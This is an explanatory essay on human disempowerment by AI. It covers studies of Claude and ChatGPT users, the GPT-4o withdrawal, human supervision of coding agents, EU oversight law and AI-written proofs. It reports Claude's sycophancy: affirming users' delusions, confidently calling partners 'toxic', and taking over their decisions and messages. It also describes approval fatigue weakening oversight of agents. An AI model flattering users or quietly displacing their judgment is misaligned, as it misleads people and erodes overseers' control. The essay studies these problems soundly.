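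The problem may be growing. Anthropic doesn't keep ordinary conversations for long, so the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. People were bringing more personal topics to Claude, but that can't fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics.

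However, people who press a feedback button are not typical users, and who presses it may have changed. As models improve, fewer people complain about simple failures, so personal conversations would make up more of the feedback even if they had not become more common. Users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues do not choose between these explanations.

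### Letting Claude write the messages

Some users in the data let Claude run their romantic correspondence, in conversations of 50 to 100 exchanges or more. They asked what to say, and Claude wrote the whole message, including the emojis. It also told them when to send it (for instance, after three or four hours), estimated their chances and planned the next steps of the relationship. The users sent the messages with few changes or none, then came back for the next one. Others did the same with break-up messages, answers for job interviews and legal documents.

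These users still decided whether to press "send", but *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that keeping the final choice over an AI-written text does not by itself give a person control over the action it implies. Someone who has approved 40 messages in a row without changing any can still reject the next one, but Claude's drafts are determining the course of the relationship. The loan officer who signs off a recommendation every minute is in a similar position.

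The researchers found signs that someone had actually acted against their own values in about 270 of the 1.5 million conversations, or 0.018%. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent a partner, an ex or a relative a message that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it at once, writing things like "it wasn't me" or saying they should have trusted their own intuition.

The true number is probably higher, because a person who regrets a message has little reason to tell the chatbot. Regret is also a biased sign, because it depends partly on how the recipient responded. Many of these messages had ended in quarrels, rejection or a blocked number. If the reply had been warm, the sender would probably not have complained, even if little of the message was their own. The cases of regret therefore mix two complaints, that the message was not really the sender's and that it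 didn't work.

We also can't tell from the study whether people who do this become worse at writing to their partners without help, because the researchers did not follow anyone from one conversation to the next.

### When the chatbot fails and when it helps

In much of what Sharma and colleagues found, the chatbot did its job badly. In the severe cases of distorted belief, Claude told people they were right that a conspiracy was stalking them, or that they really were prophets. The most common cause was *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI models to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of the truth. Such failures can do great harm. The Decoder, a news site, reports that a support group called the Human Line Project has collected about 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots. But a chatbot that doubted such beliefs would remove the problem, and developers are trying to build one.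 Anthropic says sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next.

Better models will not stop people from having chatbots write their messages. If Claude writes a more tactful apology than the user could, the user has more reason to ask for the next one. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) distinguishes *overreliance* from *overdependence*. Overreliance means trusting a system beyond what it can do, for example by accepting a wrong answer. Overdependence is a lasting habit of using the system in place of one's own judgment. The paper notes that either can arise without the other, so a person can become overdependent on a chatbot that gives excellent advice.

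Only this sort of overdependence is clearly the same kind of harm as in the cases of the pilots and accountants, and the headline rates are a poor guide to how common it is. Severe distortion of beliefs, which by definition involves a failure by the AI, was more than four times as common as severe distortion of actions. At the moderate level, though, people handed over actions about twice as often as they risked picking up false beliefs. Competent help that replaces a person's own decision may therefore be the more widespread problem, but in a milder form. Many of these cases must be harmless, since the moderate level includes people who regularly ask what they should do.

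Mistaken advice and loss of control often occur together. Claude sometimes told users that their partner was "toxic" or "narcissistic" and that they should leave. Claude was wrong to judge someone so confidently after hearing only one side of a quarrel, and it also took over a judgment that the user might have made differently after a night's sleep. A more careful chatbot would avoid the mistake, but a user who did whatever it recommended would still not be making the judgment themselves.

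Anthropic accepts that reducing sycophancy is necessary but not sufficient. In its account, people asked Claude to decide for them, without Claude pushing them to, and usually accepted the answer. Claude complied when it could have turned the question back to them.

This makes the problem hard to catch by checking one answer at a time. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that a system that can only give advice gains power over events as its user stops second-guessing it. A developer might establish before release that no single answer can do much harm, but an answer can do more harm as the user trusts the system more. Anthropic says its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

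### How approval can reward the wrong answer

The way developers train chatbots could make this worse. In one common method, the developer asks people which of several answers they prefer, uses their choices to train a *preference model*, a program that predicts how much people will like an answer, and then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. Developers now also use other methods, such as written principles, but Sharma and colleagues say that human feedback is still central.

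User feedback can come too early to reflect whether a chatbot's help worked out well. Somebody who asks for a message to an ex and gets a charming one will probably approve of it before the ex has read it. If most feedback comes at that point, training rewards whatever pleases people immediately, regardless of how things turn out.

The thumbs-up data fit this account. Users approved of all three kinds of conversation with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than of the average conversation. Approval fell well below average when a conversation contained signs that users had acted against their own values or adopted judgments that were not theirs. But it stayed above average among users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they still believed them. Even later feedback would therefore miss some of the worst cases. The Turkish pupils who practised with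 a chatbot likewise did not notice that they had learned less.

These ratings do not prove that people prefer to be disempowered, because users rated whole conversations and never saw alternative answers. Perhaps someone who asked for a script would have been just as happy with questions that helped them write their own.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model directly. They selected 360 invented prompts that tended to draw out disempowering answers and had Claude write 32 answers to each. They then took the answer that a standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, rated highest in increasingly large batches. If the model favoured disempowering answers, their share of the top-rated answers should have risen with batch size, but that share hardly changed in either direction.

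On these artificial prompts, the preference model neither encouraged nor discouraged Claude from taking over decisions, a weaker result than the theory predicts. The program that judged which answers were disempowering was inconsistent, which could have hidden a small effect. The researchers want developers to train models on how people fare in the longer run. For example, a company could ask users a week later whether they were glad they had sent the message, though few would reply and their answers would depend partly on luck.

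### A month of talking to ChatGPT

People can also come to need a chatbot for company or comfort. The best experiment on this is a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial in full. The researchers measured *emotional dependence* with a questionnaire about needing the chatbot and feeling distressed when separated from it. This is different from being unable to do a task without the chatbot, although a person could suffer from both.

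Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also assigned each participant a daily personal topic (such as what they were most grateful for), a daily impersonal topic (such as how historical events shaped technology) or a free choice of topic, which made nine groups. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study and met its conditions.

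By the end of the trial, participants on average felt slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. Neither change is strong evidence of a chatbot effect, because the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could have caused both.

The comparisons between groups are more informative, but the differences were small. Among people who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT, those who used either voice were less emotionally dependent on it than those who typed, by about a tenth of a point on a scale from 1 to 5. People given personal topics were slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than those who chose their own topics.

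Comparing people who spent equal time can mislead, however, because the assigned version affected how long they talked. They averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the engaging voice. If a pleasant voice keeps people talking and long conversations make them dependent, the comparison leaves out that part of the voice's effect and may make the voices look safer than they are. The questionnaire would also have missed some early changes, since participants first answered the questions on dependence after a week of use.

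The strongest pattern was that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. The trial did not assign anyone to heavy use, so some people may have used the chatbot more because they were having a bad month. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour, so the trial offers little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot all evening.

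Heavy use was more strongly linked to dependence among people assigned impersonal topics than among those who chose their own. Fang and colleagues suggest that some people may come to need a chatbot for practical advice and decisions more than for affection, and lose confidence in their own judgment. They did not test this, but it resembles what Sharma's group saw in users who asked Claude whether to shower or eat first.

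OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), found that emotional use is highly concentrated in a small number of users. The researchers ran automated checks on the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, looking for signs such as seeking support or expressing affection. Most of these users rarely showed most of the signs, but a few showed them in more than half of their conversations. Because this group is so small, an average over all users would barely reflect its behavior.

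### Choosing AI over people

A later analysis of the same trial found that conversation topic had a clearer effect. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked at whether participants said they would choose AI, a human, both or neither for discussing personal issues.

| Assigned conversations | Would choose AI: before / after | Would choose a human: before / after |
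|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% / 43.2% | 82.6% / 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% / 34.4% | 80.5% / 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% / 19.0% | 83.1% / 81.6% |

In a trial by Shi and colleagues, a month of personal conversations with a chatbot moved people towards AI and away from other people, while a month of impersonal ones changed almost nothing. The researchers assigned the topics, so the difference is probably not due only to the kind of people who confide in chatbots. But the groups differed by 11 points in their interest in AI before the trial, more than chance would usually produce in groups of over 300, possibly because of uneven dropout. The effect remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference. They did not observe whether anyone stopped talking to friends.

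In two further experiments, people said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, and were then randomly assigned to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. The shift occurred even among people who had originally wanted a human. A single good conversation can evidently change what people think they want, though the result might differ if the human were a friend.

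### When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

The trial used GPT-4o, a model many people knew for its warmth. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced it in ChatGPT with GPT-5 and removed most users' access to the old model. Users protested within hours, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes one user who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and some of the darkest periods of their life.

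Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts on the social network X with the hashtag #keep4o. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Many of the writers were angry at having no say. One called it a basic right to choose whom they talked to. Lai concludes that the forced removal of the model helped turn private grievances into a collective protest. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) found that nearly 10% of a much larger collection of posts were about users' rights and how companies govern AI.

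The posts can't show how common such attachment is, because they came from just 381 accounts, all using the protest's own hashtag, and people exaggerate on social media. OpenAI (2026) made such attachment seem rare when it announced that it would permanently retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure may understate how many people were attached to it, since people without a subscription could not choose it. Even so, 0.1% of hundreds of millions of users is hundreds of thousands of people. More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model, according to *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026).

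The withdrawal was in effect an unplanned test of users' reliance on the model, but nobody measured how they managed without it. The posts record grief and disrupted work, but people also grieve for a favourite café or a colleague who moves away, and can still live without them. Some users kept a form of access. OpenAI left the model available to software developers (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*), and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some people made their own substitutes.

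The episode shows that OpenAI had control, not its users. People had built working habits, and in some cases what they regarded as a marriage, around something the company could change overnight. They could only try to reverse the decision by protesting, which worked in August and failed in February. OpenAI also had reasons to act that its unhappy customers may not have wanted to hear, since most of the delusion cases the Human Line Project collected involved GPT-4o.

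OpenAI says that the protest directly shaped the personality of two later models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users can now adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is. This gives people more control over the product, but it also means that the people most attached to the old model helped decide how appealing the new ones would be.

### Comfort and willing deference

Not all of this is harmful. In week-long experiments, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot. On four of the seven days, they were also significantly less lonely than a control group. This does not contradict the MIT and OpenAI trial, because a conversation can cheer someone up that evening even if a month of long conversations is associated with seeing less of their friends.

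In about a quarter of the conversations in which Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe reliance on Claude, the user's other sources of support were absent, estranged or rejected. Telling these users to rely on other people instead may not help much.

Others use chatbots to gain more control over their own lives. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions, describes people who found that chatbots helped them think through confusing moments. One had turned a favourite chatbot character into a partner that encouraged them to step away from the conversation, but added that "it only works because I set those limits myself". This benefit depends on self-control, which the people most at risk may lack.

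People may also want someone else to decide. Sharma and colleagues say that deferring is not in itself disempowering. Children defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose to give another person authority over them. The high approval ratings, they write, could reflect a lasting human wish to defer rather than an artifact of short-term feedback. A tired parent who lets Claude plan the week's meals has given up nothing they care about. Even someone who lets it write an apology may be acting on their own values, if they mean the apology but lack the words. The study's definition depends on whether the result fits what the person believes and values.

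That definition doesn't settle the hardest cases, because people don't always know what they value until they have had to decide. Someone who works out for themselves whether to forgive a friend may discover what the friendship means to them, which they would not have learned from a good recommendation. If they had followed a chatbot's advice instead, the transcript could not show what they missed. Deferring to a chatbot also may not make people's lives go better. Sharma's group cites a randomised trial by Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice but were no better off for it in the long run.

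## People who supervise AI agents

The people who let Claude write their messages were free to ignore it and weren't employed to check its work, but for a growing number of workers, checking an AI system is part of the job. An *AI agent* is a system that pursues a goal through many steps, such as searching files, running programs and sending messages, instead of giving a single answer. The user usually has to approve some of these steps, so employers and regulators tend to treat the user as the person in control. Whether the user is in control depends on what they could realistically notice and change before clicking "approve".

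### The control problem

Researchers in *human factors*, the study of how people work with machines, have known for decades that people are bad at supervising a system that rarely fails. One name for this is the *control problem*: the supervisor of a reliable system tends to become complacent, rely on it too much, or hesitate to contradict it. (In AI safety, the same phrase often refers to keeping a very powerful AI under human control at all.)

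Bainbridge had attributed much of this to fading attention and skill, but later research put more weight on trust. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency appears mainly when people have several things to do at once. They concentrate on the tasks they do by hand and neglect the automated one. They don't do this when the system is visibly unreliable, so the neglect comes from believing the system can manage, not just from a lack of attention. Experts were as susceptible to complacency as novices, and long practice did not eliminate it. Explicit warnings about the risk did not reduce automation bias either.

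This inattention is often sensible. If a system makes one mistake in 1,000 decisions and each decision takes a minute to check, a perfect checker would spend almost 17 hours finding each mistake. Most people with other work to do would stop checking, which is a problem because the organisation still relies on them to do it.

The danger is greatest when a system works well enough that people trust it but still fails often enough to matter. Beyond that point, the danger falls as systems improve. Drivers don't check whether an automatic gearbox has chosen the right gear, and they come to no harm because it almost always has.

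### When is it safe to hand over a decision?

If people can't supervise an AI system well, an organisation making high-stakes decisions has three safer options. It can wait until the system is nearly perfect, or at least much better than a competent person, and then let it decide. It can split the decision and automate only the parts that software does almost perfectly, leaving people enough work to keep them busy. Or it can use a tool so obviously imperfect that people go on deciding for themselves, as a judge might treat a risk score as one piece of evidence. A person and the system could also take turns at some tasks to keep the person in practice, but only if both do those tasks about equally well.

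New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, a public insurer for injuries, designed a system in 2018 that divides decisions on claims between software and staff. The insurer receives about two million claims a year and accepts about 96% of them. The software, built on 12 million past claims, checks that a claim is complete, identifies the type of accident, and estimates how complex the claim is and how likely it is to merit acceptance. It can accept simple claims, such as one for stitches, but it cannot reject any, and it passes every doubtful case to staff.

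An official who trusts the software too much therefore cannot cause a claimant to lose money. At most, the software would wrongly accept the roughly 80,000 claims a year that staff would have rejected, and the insurer would bear the cost. The insurer would still need to check a sample of accepted claims, since few people complain about a payment they should not have received. New staff may also be harder to train, because they no longer handle the easy claims they could have learned from.

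Deferring to an AI system can be risky even if people wait until it outperforms them. One program correctly predicted 75% of US Supreme Court rulings, compared with 60% for a group of 83 legal experts, but it was still wrong in one case in four. Having the experts check the program adds little if they would make the same mistakes. But they might correctly predict some of the cases it handles worst, and they will stop doing so if they defer to it.

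*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how worried they were about each patient. Participants worked without AI, with an AI's predicted risk of an emergency, with the AI's notes on the patient's vital signs, or with both. Compared with working without AI, they did 53 to 67% better when the predictions were most accurate and 96 to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. In the misleading cases, they consistently mistook emergencies for routine cases and routine cases for emergencies.

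Participants working alone easily handled some of the cases that the algorithm did badly on. The AI and the nurses had different strengths, but working together did not combine them. The participants had the final say on every patient, and follow-up analysis suggested that they could not reliably tell when the AI was right. The researchers deliberately included cases where the AI did badly, so the results don't show how often it would mislead a nurse on a real ward, but they do show that a good average score is not enough reason to check its output less carefully.

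Today's agents are hard to fit into any of the three options. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI found its agents could complete 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. They did well at checking on models in training but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running finished models. A user who has watched an agent handle the checks for weeks may trust it with the coding too. To split the work safely, the user would have to know which tasks the agent can do, and that changes with each new model.

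### A working session with a coding agent

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) goes further than the control problem, arguing that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them ("oversight degrades the overseer"). It is a position paper that draws on other people's research, and the evidence is better for some steps of the argument than for others.

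Suppose a programmer asks an agent to add a feature to a travel website that lets customers cancel part of a booking and get a refund. The agent first writes an eight-step plan that looks reasonable. The programmer has not yet thought about how to build the feature, and experiments on *anchoring* show that people agree with an AI's recommendation more readily if they see it before forming their own view. The programmer may also assume that the agent will do what the plan says. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) studied how experienced developers supervise agents in practice and found them treating plans as a "faithful proxy" in this way.

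The agent then starts reading the payment code, editing files and running commands. It hits an error and changes its plan, writing an account of its reasoning throughout. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this material is long, dense and scattered, and arrives faster than anyone can properly review it. The volume is clear without an experiment, but how much of it a supervisor has to read is more debatable, since most of the commands just open files.

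A programmer's AI agent stops every few minutes to ask for permission to run a test, install software or change a setting. The programmer reads the first few requests carefully, but they all turn out to be harmless, and by the thirtieth, clicking "yes" has become a habit. This is *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The evidence for approval fatigue in people who use agents is mostly informal. Mitchell and colleagues cite an engineering article by Anthropic, an anonymous online guide, and complaints by users, including a Reddit post and a blog post in which a programmer calls the process "stultifying". Research on similar work makes these accounts believable. They also cite a study of people who became bored and distracted while supervising several drones, and another of doctors' responses to repeated computer alerts. But a doctor who dismisses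 an alert is ignoring a warning, while a programmer who clicks "yes" is letting work continue, so how often people do one may be a poor guide to how often they do the other.

Later, the agent asks whether it may change how the database records a cancelled booking. To answer well, the programmer needs to know that the agent abandoned part of its plan 20 minutes earlier and why. Psychologists call this *situation awareness*, an understanding of what is happening and what it means. Endsley and Kiris found in 1995 that people lost some of it when automation took over their decisions, and were then slower to take over from the automation. The experimental support for this step comes from much simpler automation than an AI agent.

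When the agent finishes, it presents changes to 14 files, a clear summary and passing tests. The developers studied by Dhanorkar and colleagues tended to assume that code was correct if it passed its *unit tests*, short programs that each check one small piece. If the agent also wrote the tests, they may contain the same misunderstanding of the refund rules as the code. Dhanorkar and colleagues also found that developers became "cognitively distant" from the code, which made even simple faults hard to find and fix.

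The programmer has now approved the plan, some 40 actions and the result, but might not be able to explain to a customer how a partial refund works. They could have stopped the agent at any moment, but they no longer understood the work well enough to see a reason to.

### Does supervision wear down skill?

Everything in that session could happen without the programmer losing any skill. Mitchell and colleagues also claim that skill declines over months of such work, as people stop gathering evidence, considering alternatives and solving problems for themselves. That decline would make them notice less when they supervise an agent.

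This is the weakest part of the argument. The evidence offered includes the Polish colonoscopy study, which did not establish that AI caused the doctors' detection rate to fall, and reviews and surveys that link heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking. It also includes a study that found less connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with an AI model. Less brain activity is unsurprising when a machine is helping with the task, and does not by itself show that people have lost an ability. None of these studies tested people before and after months of supervising agents.

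The case is stronger for people who never had the skill, because the people who used AI in Shen and Tamkin's study fell furthest behind at finding faults in code. Mitchell and colleagues add that experienced developers are also at risk when they use an agent in a programming language they don't know well.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that poor supervision could affect the agents, if developers train later versions on users' approvals. A tired user accepts a badly explained plan that an alert user might reject, as long as it reads smoothly. Training on the tired user's approvals would favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which are easier to approve without thinking. This is a plausible extension of what Sharma and colleagues found about users' ratings of Claude, but Mitchell and colleagues call it a "potential" feedback loop and don't show that it has happened.

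One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines and automatic text completion. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is still unfolding. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. The difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. A programmer might learn within a few weeks that requests to change the database deserve attention and requests to open a file don't. A company could use its own records to find out whether most people learn this or just approve requests faster.

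### Pauses, rotation and practice without the agent

Mitchell and colleagues propose more than 20 measures, some for companies that build agents and others for employers that use them. Several deliberately slow the user down. For example, before seeing the agent's plan for refunds, the programmer might have to write two lines on how they would handle them. The agent could also stop before a serious step and ask what the programmer is assuming in approving it, or offer a choice between alternatives instead of a single "yes" button.

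Experiments support this kind of pause better than most of the other measures. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in 2021 that making people think before they accepted an AI's suggestion reduced overreliance. But people tended to dislike these designs, so a company that adds pauses may lose customers to one that doesn't. Too many pauses would also become routine, and people would answer the questions as inattentively as before.

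Employers can also enforce breaks, split long supervision jobs among several people, and have staff alternate between working with the agent and doing the same work without it. In a 1996 experiment, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy found that people noticed more failures in an automated task after they had done it by hand for a while. That suggests rotation can restore attention as well as preserve skill. Adding a second reviewer is less reliable, since Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that people who share a monitoring task may each make less effort.

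Regular practice without the agent is meant to keep enough expertise in the organisation for somebody to judge the agent's work. It resembles the hand-flying that aviation regulators encourage and the AI-off sessions that some doctors want. A programming team can practise more safely than an airline or a hospital, because colleagues can test the code before customers use it. But if the agent does a person's day of work in an hour, a programmer who works without it one day a week gives up a lot of output.

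Employers could also test supervisors by planting known errors in an agent's work, much as airport security inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. If a reviewer misses several planted errors, the employer can offer a break or retraining. It takes less effort to watch for reviewers who spend less and less time on each change but approve just as many. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that both methods are workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge staff. Reviewers who know they are being timed can also inflate their recorded time by leaving a page open while they do something else.

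These measures will achieve little if the employer rewards speed. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want employers to drop targets that discourage careful checking, and to give the final approval to someone who doesn't benefit from the work going through. At the travel company, the reviewer would be someone whose deadline doesn't depend on the refund feature.

### AI-written code and human review

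Software companies are the best place to look for such pressure because they have handed so much of their code writing to AI so quickly. At Google, AI writes 75% of new code and human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* gives figures for Microsoft and Meta, and *Anthropic AI writes 80% of code, DeepMind accelerates science*, a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur, gives one for Anthropic.

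| Company | Date | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2024 | AI wrote 25% of new code |
| Google | Autumn 2025 | AI wrote 50% of new code |
| Google | 2026 | AI writes 75% of new code |
| Microsoft | April 2025 | AI wrote 20 to 30% of the code in some projects |
| Meta | End of 2025 | Target for agents to assist with 55% of code changes in some groups |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | AI wrote more than 80% of the code added to its products |

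The companies count different things, so the table's figures can't be used to rank them, but Google's share tripled in less than two years. The total amount of code may have grown as well. PulseAugur reports that output per engineer at Anthropic rose eightfold. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' code would now need eight hours to read all of it as carefully. According to *OpenAI's research starts compounding on itself* (Linford, 2026), OpenAI's agents do 3.1 workdays of work for each day a human works. People at these companies now either read less of the code, read it faster, or have software check much of it.

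In October 2026, Google DeepMind said that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer the AI or contribute to the work, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. That month, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* concluded that AI had automated some parts of AI research and development but had not significantly accelerated it as a whole, and that people remained involved.

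Engineers at Google DeepMind "steer or contribute" to 88% of changes, which is good evidence that they are still involved but much weaker evidence that they are in control. The phrase could cover anything from redesigning a whole change to correcting one line, and about 12% of changes needed neither steering nor contribution. To judge control, an outsider would want to know how long reviewers spend on each change, how often they reject one, and how many planted faults they catch.

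The figure may not last either. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that, in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. OpenAI says humans are still central to AI development, but people can be central to a project by choosing its goals and judging its results without understanding most of the code.

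### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can supervise them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and some kinds of policing, so the article would not normally apply to the refund project. Supervisors must be able to watch for anomalies and automation bias, and to interpret the system's output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output and to intervene in the system's operation.

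These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

Article 14 names automation bias, so Morey and colleagues are a little harsh when they complain that it calls for human oversight without examining how AI shapes people's decisions. But the article relies largely on supervisors being aware of the bias, and in the research that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, telling people about the risk did not help.

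Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, made a more basic objection before the Act was passed. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that most of the evidence shows people cannot reliably catch an algorithm's errors and biases or make up for its inflexibility. A rule that relies on people to do this is therefore harmful in itself, because it gives governments a false sense of security about adopting an algorithm and makes the officials who chose it and the company that sold it less accountable.

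A city council might reject software that stops benefit payments on its own as too dangerous, but buy the same software if a caseworker has to approve each decision. If the software then wrongly cuts off a family, the company can point out that a caseworker agreed. The caseworker is blamed for a decision they had no real control over, because they had 200 cases that day and could not see how the software had reached its answer.

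Green would instead require the agency to justify an algorithm before using it, show evidence that the proposed supervision works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review. Such evidence could resemble the tests by Morey and colleagues, which measured people and AI together both when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

This objection is strongest against a rule that requires only a person's approval. Article 14 requires more, and a demanding regulator could read "effectively" to mean that a developer must prove that supervisors catch errors under normal working conditions. A right to override also helps someone who already knows that a decision is wrong, for example because the family has turned up with the missing documents. But if regulators accept a stop button and a training course as sufficient, Green's criticism will apply in full.

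### Checking less, or having software check

One reply is that nobody should ask people to approve 40 actions. Software can do much of the checking, so people can save their attention for decisions that matter. On the travel website, an automatic test could confirm that no refund exceeds what the customer paid. The agent could edit files freely in a test copy of the site but would need a person's permission to change real bookings or move money. Another AI could read the code and point out the parts most likely to be wrong.

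Mitchell and colleagues agree with much of this. Their own proposals include automated checks, limits on what an agent may do without permission, and *batch review*, in which the agent finishes a sensible unit of work before showing it to anyone. A programmer who gets three important requests a day is more likely to think about them than one who gets 40 trivial ones an hour. Their only objection is that better tools aren't enough. Explanations can be wrong, can increase undeserved trust, and are useful only to someone who still has the knowledge and attention to question them. In the nursing experiment, adding the AI's notes to its predictions made no significant difference to the results.

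Automating the checks also shifts the problem of trust from the agent to the checking software. If that software misses only one serious fault a year, people will stop looking for faults, just as they stopped looking at the agent's work. A second AI built on the same model may share the first one's blind spots. People who see only the hardest cases will be out of practice, as Bainbridge warned.

These are reasons to choose the limits carefully, but they don't justify going back to approving every action. The New Zealand insurer limited its software so that the most likely mistake was an undeserved payment, which is much easier to tolerate than an unjust refusal. Programmers can do something similar by letting an agent act alone only where they can easily undo the result. Unlike a request for approval, that limit protects people even when nobody is paying attention.

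It also suggests a better way to judge whether someone controls an agent than counting their approvals. A manager can control a department without reading every letter it sends, by setting its rules, sampling its work and changing the rules when something goes wrong. The programmer could supervise the refund agent in the same way, but would have to decide some things in advance, such as whether a customer who cancels one of two rooms gets back half the booking fee. Otherwise the agent could set the company's refund policy without anyone noticing, because the tests can show only that the code follows a rule, not that the company meant to adopt it.

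## Mathematics: correct proofs without human understanding

A mathematical proof covers every case, unlike a programmer's tests, which cover only the cases somebody thought of. A computer can now check every step of a proof, so people can come closer to ruling out AI mistakes in mathematics than in any other field. If they still lose something by relying on AI there, the loss comes from something other than mistakes.

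### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose and leave out steps that other experts would find obvious. To use a *proof checker* such as Lean, a person or an AI system must write the theorem and the whole argument in a formal language. The program then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic.

*Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post on the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, shows how strict the proof checker Lean is. One well-known proof assumes that a computer can quickly carry out a few simple operations on strings of ones and zeros. Fortnow thought this so obvious that an earlier post with the full proof didn't mention it, but it is very complicated to prove in Lean. Lean can't check whether the formal version of a theorem matches what the mathematicians meant, so people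 still have to read that version carefully.

AI produced many proofs of this kind in autumn 2026. On 6 October, according to Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026), OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts on 372 major open problems. One, formalised in Lean, proved the unique games conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the answers to hard problems. Another gave a way to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers in about n^2.25 steps. The AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it, so many remain open.

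Later that month, OpenAI and then Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition on a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. There are 2^n combinations, so each extra variable doubles the work of trying them all. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every method would need at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed number c above zero, so cleverer methods could slow the exponential growth but not eliminate it.

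In OpenAI's method, the exponent is roughly n × (log log n)/√(log n), multiplied by a constant. The fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for any c, and the hypothesis is false. But the fraction shrinks so slowly that with a million variables it is still about 0.97 (in base-2 logarithms). *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Fortnow, 2026) predicts that no version of the method will ever beat the programs people already use for such puzzles. The result is therefore valuable mostly for what people can learn from it.

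### The Fields medallists' declaration

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao et al., 2026). It came a week after AI solved one of the field's biggest open problems, as Howlett reported in *25 winners of math's ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*.

The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems in many fields and could speed up genuine study. They object to companies treating solved problems as the goal, when solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

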